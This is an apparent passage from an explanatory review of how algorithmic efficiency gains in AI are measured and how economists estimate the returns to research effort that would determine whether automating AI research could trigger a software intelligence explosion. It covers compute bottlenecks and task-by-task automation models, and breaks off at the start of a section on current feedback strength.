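The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency, the usual measure of the technology level for AI, is to choose a benchmark score and record how much computation successive systems need to reach it. If one system needs 100 units of computation and another, two years later, needs 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. But few systems get exactly the chosen score, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Progress on one benchmark may also be faster than progress on AI tasks in general.

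A second method fits a curve that predicts performance from computation and date, so it can use data from systems with different scores. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the computation needed to train a model to a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

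Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, C. They assume that C rises in proportion to the logarithm of training computation, F:

C = m ln F + q

The slope m is the benefit of extra computation, and q is the quality of the training methods, including the data. If q rises by Δq in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δq/m).

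To find m, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168, and q rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the required computation fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The slope from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20. A lower slope gives a larger factor because computation explains less of the improvement and better methods explain more. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1 to 50.

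The third method uses the prices companies charge for running models. According to Tadepalli, the price of a fixed capability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. This decline is much faster than algorithmic progress alone, because it also reflects cheaper chips and changes in profit margins. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate the algorithmic part from models that anyone can download and run. After adjusting for hardware improvements, they find that the cost of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell 3.2-fold a year.

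Gundlach and another group of colleagues took a more experimental approach to training efficiency in the same year. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest models. The researchers account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, while changes that help equally at every size contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

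| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), training | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | 6× | 1–50× | 5 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), best methods for any amount of computation | 9× | 3–40× | 4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× | 7 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, retraining, all gains | 2.2× | not given | 10 months |
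| Gundlach and colleagues, retraining, gains at every size | 1.1× | not given | 8 years |

### Why the estimates disagree

The largest gap in the table comes from scale. Suppose a new method needs a third as much computation as the old one for small models and a thirtieth as much for large ones. If developers adopt it for small models and then build larger ones, their measured advantage over the old method grows tenfold without any new idea. Chan and colleagues note this pattern in the transformer, the design behind current language models, which gives large gains at high computation and relatively small ones at low computation. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore depended on growth in computing power. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues assume that the gain is the same at every model size because they lacked the data to test this.

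Measures of progress also differ in whether they track new capabilities or catching up with existing ones. The sixfold estimate follows the most capable models at each date, while the ninefold estimate follows the models with the highest q, even if others are more capable. A developer can often match an existing system with little computation by training on its outputs, which is called distillation. The computation used to build the original system then isn't counted. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models for this reason, but price data can include them. Catch-up progress is relevant to how many copies of an existing AI researcher a company can run, but it is a poor guide to when the first such system will appear.

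Training and running a model also need separate measures. Developers can train a small model for longer than is efficient, which raises the training cost but makes every later use cheaper. Tadepalli cites one estimate that each tenfold cut in running costs takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. A fall in price may therefore reflect more spending on training, even after adjusting for hardware. Chan and colleagues note that running efficiency most directly determines how many automated researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips, yet existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency.

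Tadepalli averages four estimates to get a 2.5-fold gain a year, giving half the weight to Gundlach's price figure and a sixth each to the 2024 language-model estimate, the gains that apply at every size, and a similar estimate for computer vision. Much of the disagreement among these estimates comes from measuring different quantities, so averaging them makes less sense than averaging noisy measurements of the same quantity. A modeller would do better to pick the quantity that the simulation needs and run the simulation separately with the other estimates. The choice has a large effect on forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

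### Staff and computation grew together

The growth of laboratory staff is less uncertain than the growth of efficiency, but the figures still vary. Tadepalli cites a count by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill in which OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year from November 2022, but elsewhere describes the same count as "almost doubling". The 2.4-fold figure for AI laboratories comes from Epoch's data. A company's headcount also includes people who do no research. Another published figure, 110% a year for software researchers, comes from a fitted model, not a headcount, so using it to calibrate a second model would build in the first model's assumptions.

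Computation has grown faster than staff. Spending on research computation has risen about 3.7-fold a year, and the computation used for the largest training runs has risen about 4.5-fold. If computation makes up two thirds of research spending, a combined measure of staff and computation grows about 3.2-fold a year. Using this measure instead of staff alone lowers r by about a quarter.

Estimating research computation over long periods requires more guesswork. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate the computing equipment in use in the United States and assume that AI research always used the same share of it. They doubt this assumption because the sales of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022.

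The joint growth of staff and computation makes their separate effects on progress hard to identify, however accurately each is counted. Suppose that both double every year, that A also doubles every year, and that each input is responsible for half of the progress. A modeller who counts only staff will find r = 1, but the true r for staff alone is 0.5. If computation then stops growing while staff keep doubling, A will rise by only about 41% a year. The historical data fit both values of r equally well as long as the two inputs always rise together.

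This matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed. Chan and colleagues conclude that the estimates of r from recent history could be too high for that case. They also describe errors that would make the estimates too low. Most estimates undercount progress because they leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as further training on specific skills and better software for using tools.

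Computation confounds the output series as well. Developers adopted new methods and larger training runs at the same time, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other when fitting a curve. Ho and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by comparing models that share a training method, but they relied on 12 models from one company. A similar separation for the effort series would require laboratories to publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

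## Estimating the parameters from historical data

Once a modeller has data series for research effort I and the technology level A, they can look for values of λ, β and θ that fit them. Erdil and colleagues compare four methods: dividing the growth rate of one series by that of the other, linear regression, maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating. Jones's law of motion has three unknown parameters, so a unique answer requires growth figures for at least three periods, or four if the modeller also has to estimate the amount of noise. Many technologies have a growth figure for only one period.

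### Dividing the growth rates

The simplest method estimates only r, by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of I. With the growth rates of American productivity and research effort given earlier (1.41% and 5.15% a year), r is about 0.27.

The division is exact if both series have reached steady exponential growth. Erdil and colleagues show that it also works fairly well for less regular series if effort keeps rising and λ is large, because the latest and largest efforts then account for most of the progress. Otherwise it can fail badly. In an earlier example with β = 0.5 and constant effort, A rose from 1 to 12.25 in five years and to 36 in ten, so dividing by the zero growth in effort gives an infinite r.

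Accumulated effort gives a better answer. A^β rises in proportion to accumulated I^λ, so with constant effort it must rise twice as much in ten years as in five:

(36^β − 1) / (12.25^β − 1) = 2

Only β = 0.5 solves this, since it gives 5 divided by 2.5. If effort varies, the modeller has to know λ before solving for β. The data in the constant-effort example contain no information about λ, because effort never changed.

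Bloom and colleagues assumed λ = 1 for the American economy and estimated β by comparing the fall in progress per researcher with the rise in productivity. They got β = 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues estimate that this method is off by a few percent in the American case, but they advise against it because the equation for accumulated effort can be used without this approximation.

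### Why steady growth hides λ and β

If A grows at a constant rate a and effort at a constant rate g, the law of motion requires λg = βa, as in the earlier solution for steady growth, so r = λ/β = a/g. The data determine r exactly, but every pair of λ and β with that ratio fits them perfectly, and a longer series doesn't separate the two.

The pairs give different predictions once growth stops being steady. The table uses the American growth rates to show what would happen if research effort suddenly doubled and then kept growing by 5.15% a year.

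| λ | β | Productivity growth just after the doubling | Years until half of the eventual gain arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 2.8% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 2.0% | 24 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 1.7% | 51 |

In all three cases productivity ends up 21% higher than it would have been. Knowing r alone is adequate for forecasting where the economy will be in a century, but not for forecasting the next decade.

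Real series fluctuate around their trends, and the fluctuations give some information about λ and β separately. As a rule of thumb, if the logarithms of A and I have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for estimating the two parameters separately is only N(1 − ρ²), where N is the actual number. For American productivity and research effort, ρ is about 0.974, so 67 yearly values are equivalent to about three.

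One solution is to take λ from other research. Erdil and colleagues cite Sequeira and Neves's review of many estimates, which finds fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers at any one time. This supports a λ below 1, though an average over many fields may not apply to the field being simulated.

### Linear regression

Taking logarithms of the law of motion turns it into a straight-line relationship:

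ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I + error

A standard regression can estimate all three parameters from this. Suppose, for example, A grows by 20% a year when A and research effort I are both 1. Later, A has reached 4, effort is still 1, and growth has fallen to 10%. Quadrupling A has halved the growth rate, so β is 0.5. Effort then rises to 4 before A has changed much, and growth returns to 20%. Quadrupling effort has doubled the growth rate, so λ is also 0.5. If effort had risen smoothly along with A, growth might have stayed at 20%, and the regression could not have separated the two effects.

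Regression needs frequent data, so that effort changes little within each interval. It also needs A to rise in every interval, because it uses the logarithm of A's growth, and zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so the method can't be applied directly to data from that period. A modeller can lengthen the intervals until A rises in all of them, but effort then varies more within each one, and the choice of length is arbitrary. Where the conditions hold, Erdil and colleagues recommend regression as a first pass and as a check on more complicated methods, which are easier to get wrong.

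### Adding chance to the law of motion

Maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating both require the probability of the observed data under given parameter values. Jones's law is deterministic, so the modeller first has to add randomness to it.

Accumulated I^λ can serve as a clock that runs faster when people do more research. In the deterministic law, A^β rises by the same amount with every tick. In the random version, the rise per tick varies, and it can have three components:

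- **Drift** is the average rise per tick. With drift alone, the result is Jones's original law.
- **Diffusion** is the sum of many small random gains and losses. Its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of ticks, so over 100 ticks the drift is 100 times as large as over one tick, but the typical random deviation is only ten times as large.
- **Jumps** are sudden large changes, such as the one that followed Stockfish's adoption of a neural network in 2020.

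Mathematicians call a process of this kind a **Lévy process** if its changes over separate stretches of the clock are independent and their distribution depends only on the length of the stretch. Without jumps, the process used for the American data is approximately

(dA)/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ dt + σ A^(−β/2) I^(λ/2) dW

The first term on the right is Jones's law. In the second, σ sets the amount of noise, and dW is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt. If effort rises enough to quadruple expected growth, the standard deviation of growth doubles. To simulate the equation in steps of a tenth of a year, a program adds 0.1 times the expected growth rate to σ√(0.1 × A^(−β) I^λ) times a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution at each step.

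Erdil and colleagues replace the normal distribution with a stable distribution for data with jumps. Its parameter α sets how fat the tails are. When α is 2, the distribution is normal, and lower values make very large changes more common.

The modeller also has to decide whether researchers working at the same time have independent or shared luck. If a hundred equal teams have independent luck, most of it averages out, and the random part of their total progress is ten times that of one team. If they all share the same luck, the random part is a hundred times that of one team. Theory doesn't settle which assumption is right, and Erdil and colleagues find that the choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

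### Maximum likelihood: American productivity and Stockfish

To use maximum likelihood, the modeller picks trial values for the parameters and calculates how probable each observed change in A would be, given the previous level and the effort in between. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and a computer searches for the parameter values that maximise it. With plenty of data and a correct assumption about the form of the noise, this is the most accurate of the four methods. If that assumption is wrong, more data may not correct the estimates, and regression can be safer.

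Erdil and colleagues fitted a model without jumps to the American data and a model with jumps to the Stockfish data. They obtained standard errors by refitting each model to 100 resampled versions of the data.

| | American productivity | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| λ (standard error) | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.39 (0.08) |
| β (standard error) | 5.42 (2.51) | 0.48 (0.07) |
| r (standard error) | 0.25 (0.06, if λ is positive) | 0.825 (0.15) |
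| r from dividing growth rates | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| p-value for an effect of effort | 0.13 | 0.004 |

In the American case, λ and β are each very uncertain, but their errors mostly cancel in the ratio r. However, the standard error of r is small only if we exclude the six of 100 refits in which λ was negative. A negative λ would mean that more research slows progress. Including those refits raises the standard error of r to 17.4.

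The p-value of 0.13 means that if effort had no effect, chance would improve the fit at least this much about 13% of the time. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growing research effort drove American productivity must have other reasons for it. Without that belief, the data also give little support to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, because rising difficulty is then not needed to explain why growth stayed steady as effort rose. This criticism of the evidence is fair, but the result doesn't show that research has no effect. The test has the equivalent of only three independent observations, so it could easily miss a large effect, and the best estimate of λ is above 1.

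Stockfish gives much clearer results because the number of tests went up and down while the program kept improving. The data consist of daily test counts and 255 measurements of efficiency. A λ of 0.39 means that doubling the number of tests makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

Dividing the growth rates overestimates r by a factor of about three here. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, while the fitted value is 0.825. The division is accurate only under steady growth, and Stockfish was far from it. At the fitted values, the influence of the starting level halves about every eight years, and the data cover only about ten. If tests kept growing by 23% a year, progress would eventually slow to 0.825 × 23%, or about 19% a year. A forecaster who used an r of 2.4 would not predict this slowdown.

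To check the result, Erdil and colleagues fitted two models to the first 80% of the data, one with an effect of effort and one without, and tested both on the rest. The model with an effect assigned the remaining data about 16 times as much probability, a modest advantage for a test on about fifty observations. They chose the 80% split so that the 2020 jump fell in the part used for fitting. With an earlier split, whichever model happened to have the fatter tail would have done better. Even with jumps allowed, the fitted model rarely produces one as large as that of 2020.

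The estimate of 0.825 is clearly above zero but only about 1.2 standard errors below 1, the threshold above which growth accelerates if a technology supplies its own research effort. The best data set on which the four methods have been tried therefore does not show whether chess software is above or below the threshold.

### Bayesian updating with a single growth rate

For most kinds of software, researchers have published only an average rate of improvement over a decade or two. Estimating three parameters from that one number requires further assumptions. A Bayesian modeller states these assumptions as a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data.

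Erdil and colleagues gave λ and β separate priors, each with a median of 1 and a 90% range from about 0.08 to 12.7. The resulting prior for r runs from 0.027 to 37.5. They measured effort by counting authors and updated the priors on one rate of progress in each of four fields. Two of the fields were SAT solvers, programs that find out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under constraints such as a fixed budget.

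| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

A single number narrows the range for r from three orders of magnitude to about one order of magnitude or less. Part of this narrowing comes from the prior. The priors for the remaining parameters depend on a time scale, which Erdil and colleagues set so that A typically starts out growing at r times the growth rate of effort. Observed progress much slower than that tends to lower the estimate of r, because diminishing returns would explain the gap. Given this choice of time scale, it is not very surprising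 that the medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning almost equal the result of the simple division, so they do not independently confirm it.

The estimates also rest on less data than the intervals suggest. The highest r in the table, for SAT solvers, depends on a two-year doubling time derived from one sentence in a paper's abstract, which reports that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the rule of thumb that hardware performance doubles every two years.

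The intervals also assume that the law of motion is correct, which can't be tested with a single growth rate. The posterior medians for λ are a warning sign because they range from 1.26 to 2.14. At those values, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which contradicts the evidence that researchers duplicate each other's work. But each 90% interval for λ also includes values well below 1, so the medians mostly show how weakly the data constrain λ by itself.

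### Estimates for current AI

Ho and Whitfill apply the same Bayesian method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measure effort by the number of papers labelled as both natural language processing and deep learning. Their central estimate of r is about 1.9, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. They repeat the calculation for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9, and that the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both extend below 1.

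Papers are a poor measure of the work inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill also estimate r from OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by a weighted average of the growth rates of computing power and staff. They use continuous growth rates of 1.1 a year for efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff. The weight on computing power is its share of research spending. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1 billion on research computation and $700 million on salaries, a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, including their shares in the company and using a broader measure of research raises it to about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill take 67% as their central figure. So

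r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The share hardly affects r, which stays between 0.93 and 0.99 for any share from 59% to 75%. The efficiency figure affects r much more. With the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmark scores, r would be about 1.6.

The same two researchers get 1.9 from papers and 0.96 from one company's inputs, which puts the estimates on opposite sides of the threshold. The company figure is probably too low because it leaves out academic research, where staff and computing power have grown more slowly. But both figures describe a period in which computing power grew along with the other inputs. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power stopped growing, and it accounts for two thirds of the effect, all their central estimates would fall by a factor of three, to below 1.

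In their Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson compare the growth of efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers. Published doubling times for efficiency range from 25 days for the video game Dota to 16 months for training image recognition systems. Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models and use 6 months for both training and running. This is between the 8-month estimate for training, which leaves out later improvements, and an estimate of about 4 months from running costs, which includes the effect of cheaper hardware. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

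If efficiency doubles every six months, r is above 1 as long as research effort grows less than fourfold a year. With the 2.4-fold growth in staff at the leading laboratories, r would be about 1.6, and with the 23% growth across the whole sector it would be 6.7. Both estimates are above 1, but neither accounts for the growth in computing power. Tadepalli uses laboratory staff and slower efficiency growth, and estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

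These estimates make an r above 1 plausible for AI software, but changing the data can shift them by more than the width of some of the intervals. They are also weaker evidence about how quickly progress would accelerate than about whether it would. Chan and colleagues average the three central estimates from Ho and Whitfill to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They calculate that if AI research were fully automated and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would go from a doubling time of 4.5 months to ten times that speed in about 17 months.

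This date depends on the difference between λ and β, which the data barely constrain. Halving both parameters leaves r unchanged, and the halved values fit a history of steady growth equally well, but the same acceleration then takes about 32 months.

A simulation should therefore draw r and λ at random and calculate β as λ/r. Drawing λ and β independently ignores the estimate of r, the only one of the three parameters that the data constrain well. In the American case, this would make r look roughly three times as uncertain as it is.

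### When promising fields attract effort

All four methods assume that effort causes progress, but progress can also increase effort. Suppose a field's technology improves by 20% in good years and 10% in bad years, regardless of research effort. If the good years attract twice as many researchers, a regression will give λ = 1, implying that doubling effort doubles progress.

A regression can also underestimate λ. Suppose the true λ is 1 and a company always hires enough researchers to keep improving its product by 10% a year. When the research becomes half as productive, the company doubles its research staff. Effort then varies a great deal while progress stays constant, and a regression that doesn't account for the changing difficulty will give λ = 0. Chip companies that plan around a regular doubling might behave like this.

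Erdil and colleagues accept that this problem could overturn their Stockfish result, since volunteers may well donate more computer time when the program is improving quickly. They worry less about it in the American case because they found no significant effect there.

Economists usually deal with reverse causation by finding an **instrument**, something that affects progress only by changing research effort. For Stockfish, a possible instrument would be a rise in electricity prices that made volunteers switch off their computers. If this halved the number of tests and progress slowed by 24%, λ would be about 0.4. The estimate would be wrong if the higher prices also discouraged developers from coding new ideas. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none that had enough data and was clearly more believable than assuming that effort doesn't respond to progress. Instruments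 also tend to make estimates noisier, so one would probably not have made the American result usable.

An experiment can avoid the problem by assigning effort at random. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving AI researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. The larger budgets then wouldn't go systematically to the most promising projects. The experiment would also separate the effects of computing power and staff, which have grown together in the historical data.

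If λ for computing power is 0.4, teams with twice the budget in such an experiment should make progress about 1.3 times as fast. If the standard deviation of results within each group is half of the average, about 40 teams per group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But improvements that work in small training runs may fail in the largest ones, and only a few companies can afford to test them there. Ho and Whitfill therefore also propose testing how well new algorithms carry over from small runs to large ones, and they don't expect experiments to settle the question.

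A commenter on their article doubts that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and would rather study what stops AI from doing the tasks involved, such as its need for large amounts of data. That would help forecast when AI can take over the research, but it would not show how quickly the research gets harder afterwards, which is what β measures. A short budget experiment can't show that either, because A has to rise a long way before the growing difficulty becomes visible. Researchers could instead repeat the experiment every year or two with the best software of the time, and compare how much progress the same budget produces.

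## Adding compute and automated researchers to the model

Staff and computing power have grown together in AI research, but in a software intelligence explosion the number of automated researchers would rise enormously while the stock of chips stayed fixed. To simulate this, a modeller has to split research effort I into parts and decide how well one can substitute for another.

### Joining labour and computing power

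Economists usually do this with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

I = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here L is research labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution σ sets how easily labour can replace computing power. (In the previous section, σ stood for noise.) At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, so modellers use its limit, K^γ L^(1−γ). I then goes into Jones's law of motion as before.

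Suppose that both weights are one half, that K stays at 1, and that automation raises L from 1 to 100 or 10,000.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 5,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

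At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). If compute K stays at 1, adding labour L shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first at 0.5, so effort can at most double. Every σ below 1 produces such a limit, though the limit can be high. At σ = 0.8, a company would get a large one-time speed-up before the shortage of chips stopped it.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out the consequences for an intelligence explosion in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They assume that an AI system can replace a human researcher completely, so the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency A. With chips fixed, growth then becomes explosive under these conditions:

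- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the familiar condition that r is above 1.
- If σ equals 1, (1−γ)λ must exceed β. With two thirds of the weight on computing power, this divides r by three, as Ho and Whitfill did when they adjusted their estimates for fixed computing power.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that research gets easier as the technology advances. A constant human staff could then produce an explosion without any AI, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

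### Two answers from the same four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to prices. Suppose computing power becomes half as expensive relative to researchers. If a company then doubles its computing power per researcher, σ is 1, and if it quadruples it, σ is 2. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

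When Whitfill and Wu define K as the computing power used for research, they estimate σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that labour can easily replace computing power. But tests on small models may reveal little about the largest ones, so they also tried defining K as the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its largest models. The estimate of σ was then −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

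The two versions produce opposite results because they use different prices for compute. Over the period, companies shifted their spending from staff towards computing power. A single computing operation became much cheaper relative to wages, so the shift looks like substitution towards the cheaper input. But the largest training runs grew so fast that a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace experiments.

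Neither version is clearly right. Adding the size of the largest training runs to the regression completely changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if raw computing power is the correct input. But the version with full-scale experiments has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they set it at one third of training computing power for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Because the number of possible full-scale experiments therefore never changes in their data, they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows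 whether it did.

Even with better software, researchers would still need full-scale experiments. With fixed chips, a company would probably use more efficient methods to train a better model with the same computing power, so a full-scale test would need as much computing power as before. Learning more from small tests would help. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs. In the example with σ = 0.5, 100 times the labour raises effort only 1.98-fold, but effort would rise 18-fold if experiments a tenth of the size also became as informative as the current ones.

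A modeller should run the simulation separately with each estimate rather than average them, because the average, about 1.2, would remove the bottleneck from every run.

### Automating one task after another

Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI can do all of the research. In his model, research consists of many tasks, of which AI can do a share α. The chips that run AI researchers supply as much labour on those tasks as X humans would, and L human researchers do the rest. The tasks are complements, with σ below 1, so a surplus on some tasks only partly makes up for a shortage on others. (Here σ describes how one task can replace another, not how labour can replace experiments.)

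If AI labour is plentiful relative to the share of tasks it can do, humans work only on the remaining tasks, and research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If AI labour is scarcer than that, some humans also work on the automated tasks, and R is L + X. The table gives R for L = 1 and σ = 0.5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 1,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
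|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, going from 10 to 1,000 AI researchers per human barely speeds up research, because the human half of the work limits the pace. When there are only 10 AI researchers per human, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% doesn't speed up research either, because it only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

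The limit in the last column is L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)). With σ = 0 and 90% of tasks automated, the limit is 10, the same as for the earlier project with one slow task in ten. Raising σ to 0.5 increases the limit to 100, because plentiful results from the automated tasks partly make up for scarce human work.

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% by August, with no more than broad oversight from staff. If α equalled that 26% share, unlimited AI labour could only about double research effort. The true gain could be larger, since AI also speeds up work it can't complete alone.

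### Why both conditions must hold

In Tadepalli's model, a higher technology level A increases the AI labour that each chip supplies, which rises as A^η, and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do, which shrinks as A^(−μ). Research effort cannot exceed total labour, which eventually rises as A^η, or the human limit, which rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research effort therefore grows at the slower of these two rates.

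Jones's law of motion then requires that slower growth to outpace the rising difficulty of research. An explosion needs both of these ratios to be above 1:

- efficiency returns: λη/β
- capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β)

If only the efficiency returns are above 1, the company gets ever more AI labour for the tasks it has already automated, but human work on the remaining tasks eventually limits progress. If only the capability returns are above 1, AI can do nearly everything, but there are too few AI researchers to keep up as research gets harder. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they raise the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can support.

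With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and η = 1, efficiency returns are 1.2, as in the earlier accelerating example. If σ = 0.5, capability returns exceed 1 only if each doubling of A removes more than about 25% of the tasks that still need humans. If it removes 20%, capability returns are 0.77 and the acceleration eventually fades. If it removes 30%, they are 1.24 and growth keeps accelerating, even though some tasks still need humans at every finite level of A. This result is useful to forecasters who can observe only partial automation, because explosion models usually start from full automation.

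To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human-only share is shrinking. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He also assumes that task lengths have a Pareto tail, and estimates an index of 1.31 from 96 tasks in METR's tests. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. After attributing 46% of the growth in time horizons to software, he gets capability returns of about 3.5. His efficiency returns are only 1.07, as given in the previous section, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions hold in about half of his simulation runs.

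The capability figure seems less secure than its distance from 1 suggests. METR's tasks have clear instructions and outcomes, while some short research tasks, such as deciding which of two results to trust, may stay difficult for AI. Tadepalli also counts an AI system as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. He replies that the horizon for 80% success has grown at the same rate, which answers the objection as long as both horizons keep growing at the same rate.

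His model also leaves out computing power for experiments, as he points out. A simulation can include it by calculating research labour first and then joining it to experimental computing power:

```
def labour(alpha, X, L, s):       # s = substitution between tasks
    if alpha >= X / (L + X):
        return L + X
    p = (s - 1) / s
    return (alpha**(1/s) * X**p + (1 - alpha)**(1/s) * L**p)**(1/p)

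def effort(K, R, gamma, s):       # s = substitution of labour for compute
    q = (s - 1) / s
    return (gamma * K**q + (1 - gamma) * R**q)**(1/q)
```

This version works for s between 0 and 1. With 90% of tasks automated and X = 100, labour rises 55-fold. If K stays at 1 and both γ and the second elasticity are 0.5, effort rises only 1.96-fold. In that case, fast progress on both of Tadepalli's margins would not produce an explosion.

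### How fast progress could go after full automation

In Chan and colleagues' calculation from the previous section, r is between 1.2 and 1.9, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appears. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The results depend heavily on the assumption about bottlenecks. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and without a bottleneck, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If σ is 1 and computing power has two thirds of the weight, the effective λ falls to 0.47, and each doubling takes 46% longer than the one before. With σ still at 1, progress accelerates only if the weight on computing power is below about 28%.

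The calculation also starts from today's pace, which leaves out the jump in labour at the moment of automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. If labour rose 10,000-fold, research effort would rise about 22-fold at σ = 1, again with two thirds of the weight on computing power, but by only half at σ = 0.5. Full automation could therefore speed up progress suddenly or hardly at all, depending on σ.

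### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips. They take how strongly each step in the feedback loop responds to the step before it, and multiply these responses together.

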